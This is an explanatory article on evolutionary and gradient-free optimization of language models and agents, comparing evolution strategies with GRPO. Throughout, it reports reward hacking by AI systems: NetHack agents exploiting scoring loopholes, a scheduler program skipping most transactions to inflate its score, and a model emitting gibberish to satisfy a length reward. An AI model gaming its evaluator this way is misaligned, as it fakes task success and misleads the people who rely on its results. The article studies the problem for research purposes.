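# Evolutionary and gradient-free optimization in AI alignment: uses and risks

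## How search by variation and selection works

Gradient-free optimization means improving something by comparing the scores of variants, without computing derivatives. Evolutionary algorithms, the best-known family of these methods, start with a set of candidates, make altered copies, score the copies and keep the better ones. Engineers have designed robot gaits, telescope lenses and computer programs this way for decades. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, have used gradient-free methods to tune language models, choose among a model's answers, rewrite its instructions and search for inputs that make it fail. These methods are attractive because they need only a score, but that also makes them risky, because they keep whatever scores well, even if it doesn't do the job.

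### One generation

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, and that a computer can supply all three. Replication is copying a piece of data, variation (or *mutation*) is changing part of the copy, and selection is discarding the low scorers. They compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides in advance that speed matters and breeds from the fastest animals. In software, the breeder's preference becomes a score, called the *fitness*, and the *evaluator* is whatever produces that score, such as a test suite, a physics simulator or another AI model. The candidates held at one time form the *population*.

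*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a generation in four steps:

1. Sample parents from the current population.
2. Make offspring, by mutating a parent or by combining parts of several.
3. Score the candidates.
4. Select a new population, using the scores.

For example, suppose each candidate is a single number $x$ and the evaluator returns $100 - (x-7)^2$, so the best possible answer is 7. The search program has no access to this formula and can only submit a number and receive its score. It starts with 1, 4, 9 and 12, keeps the two highest-scoring numbers, and makes one child from each by adding random noise.

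| Candidate | Where it came from | Fitness | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting population | 64 | dropped |
| 4 | starting population | 91 | kept |
| 9 | starting population | 96 | kept |
| 12 | starting population | 75 | dropped |
| 6 | child of 4 (noise +2) | 99 | joins |
| 11 | child of 9 (noise +2) | 84 | joins |

The average fitness has risen from 81.5 to 92.5 and the best from 96 to 99. One of the two mutations was harmful, but this matters little because the next round of selection will drop 11. The improvement comes from *selection pressure*, the tendency of a scoring and selection rule to make some traits more common, in this case closeness to 7.

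The new leader, 6, descends from the second-best parent, the 4. A greedier rule that kept only the top scorer would have discarded the 4 before it could produce the 6. Keeping several different candidates reduces the risk of losing a useful line of descent, and much of the design work in evolutionary algorithms goes into deciding how much diversity to keep.

### Gradients, and what to do without them

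Gradient-based methods calculate the slope of the score at the current point and step in the direction that improves it. (The usual name, gradient descent, comes from minimizing an error; maximizing a score is the same thing with the sign reversed.) In the toy case, the slope at $x=4$ is $-2(4-7)=6$, so a step of one-tenth of the slope moves the candidate to 4.6, where it scores about 94.2. This step needed only one candidate and produced no failed children. With two or three numbers to adjust, the advantage over random variation is small. But a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a single calculation, backpropagation, gives the slope for every weight at once. Random variation has to search all those directions together by trial and error. This is why gradients dominate the training of neural networks.

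Gradient-based methods need a slope that exists and that someone can compute. Often neither condition holds. A program that passes seven tests out of ten will usually still pass seven after a tiny edit, so its score is flat almost everywhere and then jumps. A prompt is made of words, which can't be increased by a small amount the way numbers can. A judge model's verdict that "response A is better" doesn't include a gradient. A developer who uses a commercial model through its programming interface gets text back but can't access the weights, which stay on the company's servers. In all of these cases, the search has only variants and their scores to work with.

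Gradient methods can also work from a bare score. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method now standard in tuning language models, differentiates the model's output probabilities, never the score, and uses the score to decide which outputs to make more likely. One common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. A method is gradient-free if it doesn't need derivatives of the thing it is changing, which is true of evolutionary algorithms but not of GRPO.

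### Tuning a language model after pretraining

A pretrained language model can continue a text but cannot reliably answer a question. Developers then train it on example answers, and after that with reinforcement learning, a sequence described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). During reinforcement learning, either a *reward model* or an automatic checker scores the model's outputs. A reward model is a second model that learns to score outputs from preference data, typically people's choices between pairs of answers. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the two standard cases of a checker: known correct answers in mathematics and a test suite in programming.

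Developers often subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from where it started. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the output distribution of the tuned model and $Q$ that of the original,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. If a model originally answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time and now does so nine times in ten, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. The penalty is meant to stop the model from producing odd outputs that happen to score well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs leave it out.

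### What the search can vary

The evolutionary loop is indifferent to what a candidate is, provided something can copy it, change it and score it. Alignment researchers have put quite different things into it:

- A model's weights. Evolution strategies, which Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to entire language models, add random noise to the weights and move them toward the noise that scored well.
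- The choice among outputs. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, which amounts to one round of selection with no mutation.
- Prompts. In one of the set-ups in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), a candidate is a written instruction for summarizing dialogues. A fixed model, GPT-4o mini, follows the instruction on sample dialogues, and the fitness measures how closely its summaries match reference ones.
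- Attacks. In red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, a candidate is a prompt and its fitness is how badly the target model behaves. Quality-diversity search collects many attacks of different kinds instead of a single best one.
- Programs. A language model edits code and the evaluator runs it, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.
- Whole agents. Here the candidate is the scaffold of instructions, tools and control code around a model, which *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves for writing code that is both functional and secure.

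When the candidates are prompts, attacks, programs or agents, a language model now usually produces the mutations. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 152 papers that combine the two fields, most of them from the last two years of a search period that began in January 2023. Unlike random noise, a language model's edits can take into account what the candidate is for and what went wrong with it. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) describes a system that uses language models for both editing and evaluation. One model turns the user's request into a list of requirements, a judge model grades each candidate against the list, and the judge's written criticism guides the next edit. This design can be used for tasks that have no objective test, but its evaluator has whatever weaknesses language models have.

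### When the score and the task come apart

No evaluator measures exactly what its designers want. *Reward hacking* is raising the evaluator's score without doing the intended task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the discrepancy as a "proxy gap",

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{\star}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y),$$

where $r^{\star}$ is the true quality of output $y$ for input $x$ and $\tilde r$ is the score it receives. An output that scores better than it deserves has a negative gap. Each common evaluator leaves a gap of its own. A reward model squeezes the varied judgments of many people into one number, and a confident tone or tidy formatting may survive the squeeze better than accuracy does. A judge model passes on its own blind spots. A checker that looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess.

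*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of how good a proxy must be before it is safe to optimize. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two behaviours in opposite orders. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) has a higher proxy score but a lower true value than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). If it earns points for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal can occur. Unhackable proxies are rare. If the robot can also act at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours just as the true reward does,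 or if one of the two rewards is constant.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this demanding standard is conservative, because it depends on whether a reversal is possible, not on whether a search would run into it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which counts behaviour as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than some ordinary baseline. In its traffic example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block a highway on-ramp. Traffic on the highway flows freely and the average speed rises, but the cars waiting on the ramp do not move, which is a worse result than human drivers achieve.

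Neither definition mentions gradients. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search process that tends to move toward higher proxy scores, which includes evolutionary algorithms. Researchers in evolutionary computation encountered the problem long before language models. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, using average ground speed over ten seconds as the fitness measure and hoping they would walk. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often easier to find than a real solution, and that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common surprise in their field.

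### Selecting for a flaw that nothing represents

Selection can produce such results even when nothing in the system has spotted a weakness and set out to exploit it, so calling them cheating can be misleading. In an invented example, a team evolves 100 prompts for a chatbot that answers history questions, and a judge model scores the answers out of 100. All the prompts start with a score of 70, which accurately reflects the quality of their answers. The judge happens to give five extra points to any answer that ends with a source, but it cannot look the source up.

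A random edit now adds "end with a source" to one prompt. The chatbot cannot look up sources, so it makes many of them up. The true quality falls to 60 while the score rises to 75. In each generation, the team's software keeps the top fifty prompts and copies each twice. Without further mutations, the number of prompts with the new line goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 100, so every prompt has it after seven generations.

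No part of this system represents the fact that the judge cannot check sources. The edit was random, the judge added its usual points, and the selection step compared numbers. A real improvement worth five points would have spread at the same rate. Someone who read the winning prompt afterwards would find little sign of the problem, because asking for sources looks like good practice.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents trained on the dungeon game NetHack. Many high scorers in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's goal. The paper says the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

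When a language model makes the mutations, exploits may no longer be accidental, because the model may be able to read the scoring code and aim an edit at its weak spot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure and reports one run that produced a new kind of list with its own definition of "length". The selection step treats targeted and accidental exploits alike, and either kind can take over the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score may dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

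### What wider search finds

Searching broadly can help because one line of improvement may get stuck where another would not. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for evolved programs. They ran each of three evolutionary strategies forty times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and the same language model throughout. On a task about broadcasting data cheaply, the strategy EvoX ranked last when judged by a single run and first when judged by the best of forty. Longer runs did not always substitute for more runs. On a scheduling task for language-model servers, EvoX did best with runs of only 60 iterations.

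Some of this benefit comes from making many attempts rather than from evolution. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling, in which a model produces many answers from scratch, can often match evolutionary search while generating a fraction of the text. An evolved result that beats a single attempt is therefore little evidence that evolution helped until it has been compared with many independent attempts that together generate the same amount of text.

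Broad search is just as good at finding flaws in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues also tested search strategies on ordering 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked that the schedule contained no errors, but not that it contained all the transactions. In two of its 40 runs, the AdaEvolve strategy produced programs that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The best of these scored 21,277, over four times any earlier result. AdaEvolve also had the highest average score per run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX, the only one of the three strategies whose best program scheduled every transaction. But if both exploiting runs scored near 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, and AdaEvolve's lead came from the exploit. A researcher who ran AdaEvolve once would have had a one-in-twenty chance of seeing the exploit.

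More capable search has the same effect without any evolution. Dharna and colleagues recount a NetHack experiment in which the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed, but the environment recorded a 40% success rate for a new training method that used a language model's estimates of progress as an extra reward. The agent got these successes by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then changed appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, which the environment counted as reaching it. The same loophole was available to the earlier methods, but their searches never found it.

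## Evolving a model's weights

Evolution strategies (ES) tune a model's weights using only random noise and scores. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less likely to lead to reward hacking than reinforcement learning is. In one of their experiments, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, exploited a flawed reward and ES did not. If they are right, ES would be an exception to the pattern in which stronger search finds more loopholes. But their evidence comes from a single simple task, and other researchers have found that ES can damage abilities the model already had.

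### One update

Call the full list of weights $\theta$. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw $N$ lists of random noise, $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N$, each as long as the list of weights, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each list, build a perturbed model with weights $\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ is a small number that sets the size of the noise. Run this model on the task and record its reward $R_i$.
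3. Standardize the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the results $Z_i$.
4. Throw the perturbed models away and move the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose the model has one weight, and three perturbed models earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.82.

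| Noise $\varepsilon$ | Reward $R$ | Standardized reward $Z$ | $Z\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The last column adds up to 2.45, and dividing by three gives a step of about $0.82\alpha$. The worst model raises the weight as much as the best one does, because its noise was negative and its reward was below average. The middle model contributes nothing because its reward was average.

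This method discards every perturbed model, whereas in the evolutionary loop good candidates survive and have offspring. Selection happens when the single parent is updated, because perturbations that scored better have more influence on how its weights change.

Standardizing the rewards can amplify small flaws in an evaluator. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give exactly the same step as 0, 1 and 2. So if the perturbed models are equally good at the task but differ by a hundredth of a point on some quirk of the evaluator, the weights still move a full-sized step toward the quirk. GRPO has the same weakness because it standardizes rewards within each group of answers.

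### What the update is climbing

The sum in step 4 estimates a slope, even though nobody has differentiated anything. The slope belongs to a smoothed version of the reward,

$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

which is the average reward over the whole cloud of perturbed models around $\theta$. Its gradient is $\frac{1}{\sigma}\mathbb{E}[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]$. Multiplying each reward by its noise and averaging therefore points, on average, in the direction that raises the cloud's score fastest.

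This helps when the reward jumps instead of changing gradually, as it does in many reasoning tasks because an answer is either right or wrong. For example, suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its reward is 1 if $\theta$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. At $\theta=-\sigma$ the reward is flat, so its slope gives no guidance. But about 16% of the perturbed models land at or above 0, so the smoothed reward is about 0.16. Moving the weight to $-0.5\sigma$ raises it to about 0.31. The smoothed reward keeps rising with $\theta$ both before and after the jump.

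Unlike ES, GRPO keeps one set of weights and gets varied answers by picking each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the model's output probabilities. A long answer then involves thousands of random choices and only one reward at the end. Qiu and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which each perturbed model always picks its most probable token. Each model therefore gives one fixed answer per question, and every difference in score comes from the weights. They argue that this makes ES updates less erratic on tasks with long answers.

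### Making it fit on the hardware

A model with 7 billion weights and a population of 30 needs 210 billion random numbers per update. Storing them would take far more memory than the model itself. But a random number generator produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so the program can store 30 seeds and regenerate the numbers as needed. It adds this noise to one layer at a time, evaluates the perturbed model, and subtracts the noise to restore the original weights. Machines working in parallel need to exchange only seeds and rewards. The method doesn't use backpropagation, so it doesn't have to store gradients either.

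Speed is harder to fix. Graphics processors are fast when they can apply one weight matrix to many inputs at once, and ES gives every member of the population its own weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a method called EGGROLL that gets round this with simpler noise. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it draws two thin matrices, $A$ with $m$ rows and $B$ with $n$ rows, each only $r$ columns wide, and uses

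$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^{\top}$$

as the noise. With $r=1$ and a matrix 4,096 on each side, a perturbation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The perturbed layer's output for an input $x$ is

$$(W+\sigma E)x = Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}A(B^{\top}x).$$

The compute-heavy multiplications by $W$ can now run together for the whole population, and each member adds its own correction with little extra compute. For billion-weight models with large populations, Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up over ordinary ES, and up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Although each perturbation has only rank one, the weighted sum of thousands of different ones can change a weight matrix in every direction.

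Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the simplification adds almost no randomness to the search but does introduce a bias. For a matrix 4,096 wide, rank-one noise increases the variance of the update by 0.098%. The average update, however, is no longer exactly the slope of the smoothed reward, and it need not be the slope of any function. Kaya and Hashemi construct a reward on 2×2 matrices for which the search moves away from the best point. The bias disappears when the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, and for other smooth rewards it shrinks with smaller noise or higher rank. They also propose a variant, LOO-ROLL, that evaluates each perturbation once, whereas the released EGGROLL code evaluates it with both a plus and a minus sign. In fourteen comparisons at equal training time, the variant did significantly better in eleven and significantly worse in none.

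### Results on reasoning tasks

Qiu and colleagues mainly tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The February 2026 version of their paper compares ES with five reinforcement learning set-ups, including PPO (an older standard method), GRPO and a revised form called Dr.GRPO. They used the same ES settings for every model ($N=30$, $\sigma=0.001$, $\alpha=0.0005$) but searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run. The table shows accuracy in percent.

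| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES beat the baselines on all seven models, but the baselines' scores depend heavily on implementation. On the smallest Qwen model, one version of GRPO reached 0.5% and another reached 13.0%. On standard mathematics benchmarks, where other groups had already refined their reinforcement learning methods, ES was competitive but did not lead overall. ES also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and a 3-billion-weight model's score from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, though neither test included a reinforcement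 learning run for comparison.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code against a different GRPO implementation and got the opposite ranking. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points. The exception was Countdown on Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Qiu and colleagues reported 16.8% for ES on that model and at most 14.9% for GRPO, so the two groups' ES scores are close but their GRPO scores differ by more than twenty points. The training and evaluation details differ too, but it looks as if much of the apparent advantage of ES on this model came from a weak GRPO baseline.

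EGGROLL's advantage over GRPO varied with the model. Using RWKV-7, a recurrent model, Sarkar and colleagues reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. RWKV-7 needs little memory per answer, which leaves room for a large population. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel on one processor, while GRPO could generate 64. With Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally.

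ES works with 30 perturbed models and billions of weights, which is surprising because earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights at most. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *HYPER-ES* that in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular useful one. For 7 billion weights, the typical cosine of the angle is around 1/84,000. Their method avoids this problem but is only partly gradient-free. It runs GRPO for seven steps on each of several subsets of the data, keeps the resulting weight changes as directions, and evolves only the proportions in which to mix them. This beat ordinary GRPO by about one percentage point with 10% fewer gradient updates.

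A small population may be enough to train a large pretrained model partly because many different changes can improve the model, so random noise doesn't need to hit one particular direction. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with populations from 8 to 64. For the model with 0.5 billion weights, cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the reward by 0.035 after 300 updates. For the model with 3 billion weights, the same cut lowered it by only 0.003. The larger model needed fewer perturbations, although it had six times as many dimensions to search.

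### A reward that measured only length

In a separate experiment on reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions concisely, using a reward that measured only how short the answers were. A short string of gibberish could therefore score as well as a short correct answer.

With no KL penalty or a very small one, GRPO sometimes found this exploit and produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols. ES, which had no KL penalty, did not produce such answers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over four runs per setting, after 1,000 iterations. The figures for the first two GRPO settings exclude runs with reward hacking.

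| Method | KL penalty weight | Conciseness reward | KL divergence from the original model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES, $\sigma=0.001$ | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
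| ES, $\sigma=0.0015$ | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

ES got rewards as high as GRPO's with less drift, and its results varied much less from run to run. This is a practical advantage, because a developer using GRPO has to find a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit, and the right strength probably differs from task to task. But GRPO avoided the exploit once the penalty was slightly higher, and at a weight of 0.0167 it earned more reward than the first ES setting.

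The two ES settings also add up to only eight runs. If ES hacked this reward in one run out of five, eight clean runs would still happen about 17% of the time. Answers made of ordinary words can also be wrong, and neither the length reward nor the KL divergence measures whether the short answers were correct.

### Does averaging penalize exploits?

Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to what ES optimizes. GRPO improves a single model, while ES improves the average score of a group of nearby models. They suggest that a hacked solution usually has bad solutions around it, so the average score of its group is low.

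Averaging scores over perturbed weights steers ES away from only some exploits. Suppose an honest way of doing the task scores 0.6 in every perturbed model, while an exploit scores 1.0 where it works and 0 where it fails. If the exploit works in 20% of the perturbed models, it averages 0.2 and ES favours the honest solution. If it works in 90%, it averages 0.9 and ES favours the exploit. The exploit has the advantage whenever it works in more than 60% of them. The averaging can also count against good behaviour. A correct method that scores 1.0 but works in only half the perturbed models averages 0.5, and would lose to an exploit that reliably scores 0.6.

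Some exploits may survive ES noise better than others. Producing a particular string of odd symbols might depend on precise weight values, but a general habit of writing at length, sounding confident or agreeing with the user probably doesn't. Developers worry about these general habits when they train on human preferences. Nobody has measured how often either kind of exploit survives ES noise in a language model.

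Averaging protects against fragile exploits only if the noise is large enough to break them. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if the noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$ as the number of weights $d$ grows, the ES update turns into an ordinary gradient step on the unsmoothed reward, so this protection disappears. The theorem describes a limit, under assumptions about how the weights are scaled, so it doesn't establish whether a given training run is in that regime. Greedy decoding gives one clue, because it makes a model's answers deterministic. Weight changes too small to alter any token then leave the score unchanged, so ES can learn only if its noise is large enough to change some answers. The noise in the length experiment must have been that large, but changing some answers is a much weaker condition than breaking an exploit.

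Qiu and colleagues also raise a competing explanation, that ES may have been less likely to come across the exploit. GRPO samples tokens at random, so every answer includes thousands of chances to hit an odd symbol, and one hit earns a reward that makes the symbol more likely next time. Under greedy decoding, a perturbed model outputs the symbol only if the noise makes it the most probable token. If this is why ES didn't learn the exploit, the protection comes from limited exploration, and a larger population, larger noise or a longer run might remove it. EGGROLL would be a natural method for testing this, since its largest experiment used a population of more than a million.

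An experiment could separate the two explanations by starting ES from a model trained with GRPO to the point of producing gibberish. If averaging penalizes the exploit, ES should reduce the gibberish. If ES had only failed to find the exploit, the gibberish should stay. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need direct evidence for their broader hypothesis that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward.

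One length-based task can't settle whether ES is less susceptible to reward hacking. Its exploit was crude enough that anyone reading the output would notice it. The experiment used only one model, and its reward was a fixed formula without the subtler errors of a learned reward model or a badly written test suite. Nevertheless, the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of Qiu and colleagues' paper lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the general advantages of ES. No later study appears to have given ES and GRPO the same exploitable reward and counted how often each exploits it. The follow-up comparisons mostly use problems with checkable answers and measure accuracy or forgetting.

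### Training on human preferences

The closest thing to a further test comes from Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, who used ES with learned reward models. Their method shrinks the search before it starts:

1. Train the model on example answers in the usual way, with gradients. This stage uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix alone and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices.
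2. Split each thin matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
3. Freeze the directions and evolve only the strengths. For a model with 7 billion weights, this leaves roughly 1,800 numbers to search.

The evolutionary step uses CMA-ES, a version of ES that learns the shape of its noise, spreading it more widely along directions that have ranked well. As in the larger methods, machines exchange only seeds and rewards. On 128 processors, ESSA reached a target score in mathematics 7.8 times faster than GRPO applied to the same kind of LoRA corrections. The speedup comes from parallel work and simpler steps, often without needing fewer responses. In an instruction-following test, ESSA generated and scored about 1.76 million responses, compared with about 123,000 for GRPO. With a slow or expensive evaluator,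 such as a large judge model, that difference could cancel the benefit.

On GSM8K, ESSA scored 86.7%, against 82.3% for GRPO with LoRA and 87.0% for GRPO applied to all the weights. On instruction following, ESSA scored 55.5%, GRPO with LoRA 48.3% and GRPO on all the weights 69.2%, so restricting the search lowered the score there. Part of ESSA's performance comes from the small search space rather than from evolution. Plain random search over the same strengths reached 84.2% on GSM8K, also above GRPO with LoRA. On the harder MATH500 benchmark, however, random search scored 63.6%, while the better evolutionary methods scored up to 75.4%.

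Korotyshova and colleagues ran two experiments with learned rewards. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings of assistant answers, with a reward model called ArmoRM. ES and GRPO both raised the reward, but ES stayed closer to the starting model. The relative change in the LoRA weights was 2.4 for ES and 4.2 for GRPO, and the randomness of the ES model's outputs hardly increased. Yet its answers became 19% longer, compared with 15% for GRPO. Longer answers may be more helpful, or they may just score higher with the reward model. Either way, staying close to the starting model did not prevent ES from changing a trait across the model's answers.

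The second experiment trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and safety on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. ES achieved a higher reward than GRPO. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, then compared the two models' answers to new prompts. It preferred ES in 12% of cases and GRPO in 12%, and rated the remaining 76% as ties. ES could have earned its extra reward by exploiting quirks in the reward model, or its answers could have improved by too little for GPT-4o to detect. Korotyshova and colleagues describe the result as parity. It doesn't support the idea that ES is safer to use with a learned reward, and it isn't clear evidence of reward hacking either.

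### More correct answers within reach

Even when the reward is sound, ES and GRPO seem to change a model in different ways. Ba and colleagues measured this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If the model gets a question right with probability $p$, Pass@K for that question is $1-(1-p)^K$.

A model can improve at Pass@1 while getting worse at larger K. On a two-question test, a model that always solves the first question and never the second scores 50% however many times it tries. A model that solves each question 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt but 99.7% with sixteen. GRPO can push a model toward the first pattern because it keeps strengthening answers that were already likely to succeed, which makes the model's outputs less varied.

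Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K with ES and GRPO, using about the same amount of computation, and tested them on six tasks. The averages, in percent, were:

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | before tuning | 41.0 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
| | GRPO | 42.9 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| | ES | 41.5 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before tuning | 44.1 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
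| | GRPO | 47.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| | ES | 45.9 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before tuning | 60.1 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| | GRPO | 61.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| | ES | 59.6 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

GRPO scored higher than ES on every model with a single attempt, but lower with many attempts. In 15 of the 18 pairings of a model and a task, GRPO lowered both Pass@16 and Pass@32 from their starting values. The effect is clearest on Llama. On the largest Qwen model, ES hardly changed the scores for many attempts and slightly lowered Pass@1. When a reasoning model was trained on more difficult mathematics, both methods raised Pass@16 and Pass@32, and ES led GRPO by less than one point.

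Ba and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the variety within the population. If one perturbed model solves a question 20% of the time and another solves it 80% of the time, asking each once gives at least one correct answer with probability $1-0.8\times0.2=0.84$, compared with 0.75 for asking a single model with a 50% success rate twice. But ES discards the perturbed models and keeps one set of weights. Ba and colleagues prove that the benefit can carry over to the final model, but the proof depends on conditions about how closely the update follows the better members of the population, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theory.

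### Forgetting

Qiu and colleagues write in their impact statement that models tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, but they did not test this. A model learns its guardrails before this tuning, so it matters whether ES preserves earlier learning in general, and the evidence on that conflicts.

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown examples and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, the ES weights had moved about 1,000 times as far from the original as the GRPO weights had. ES had changed nearly all the weights, whereas GRPO had barely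 changed about 95% of them. Abdi and colleagues conclude that these large, dense changes cause the forgetting. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) also found a loss of general knowledge when they trained a model with ES on four tasks in turn. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, they explain the drift in the weights as a random walk in directions that hardly affect the reward.

Ba and colleagues agree that ES moves the weights much further, 41 to 44 times as far in their runs, but they dispute that the distance causes the harm. In models trained with ES, they undid every weight change smaller than 0.0015. This returned 78% to 93% of the changed weights to their original values, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. Most of the gains came from a minority of larger changes, many of them in the network's attention layers and the layers that rescale its signals.

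This makes it plausible that much of the drift is harmless, but the test measured only the trained task, so it doesn't show whether the small changes hurt anything else. The part that matters is also still large. In the 7-billion-weight model, the changes that remained moved the weights about 27 times as far as GRPO had.

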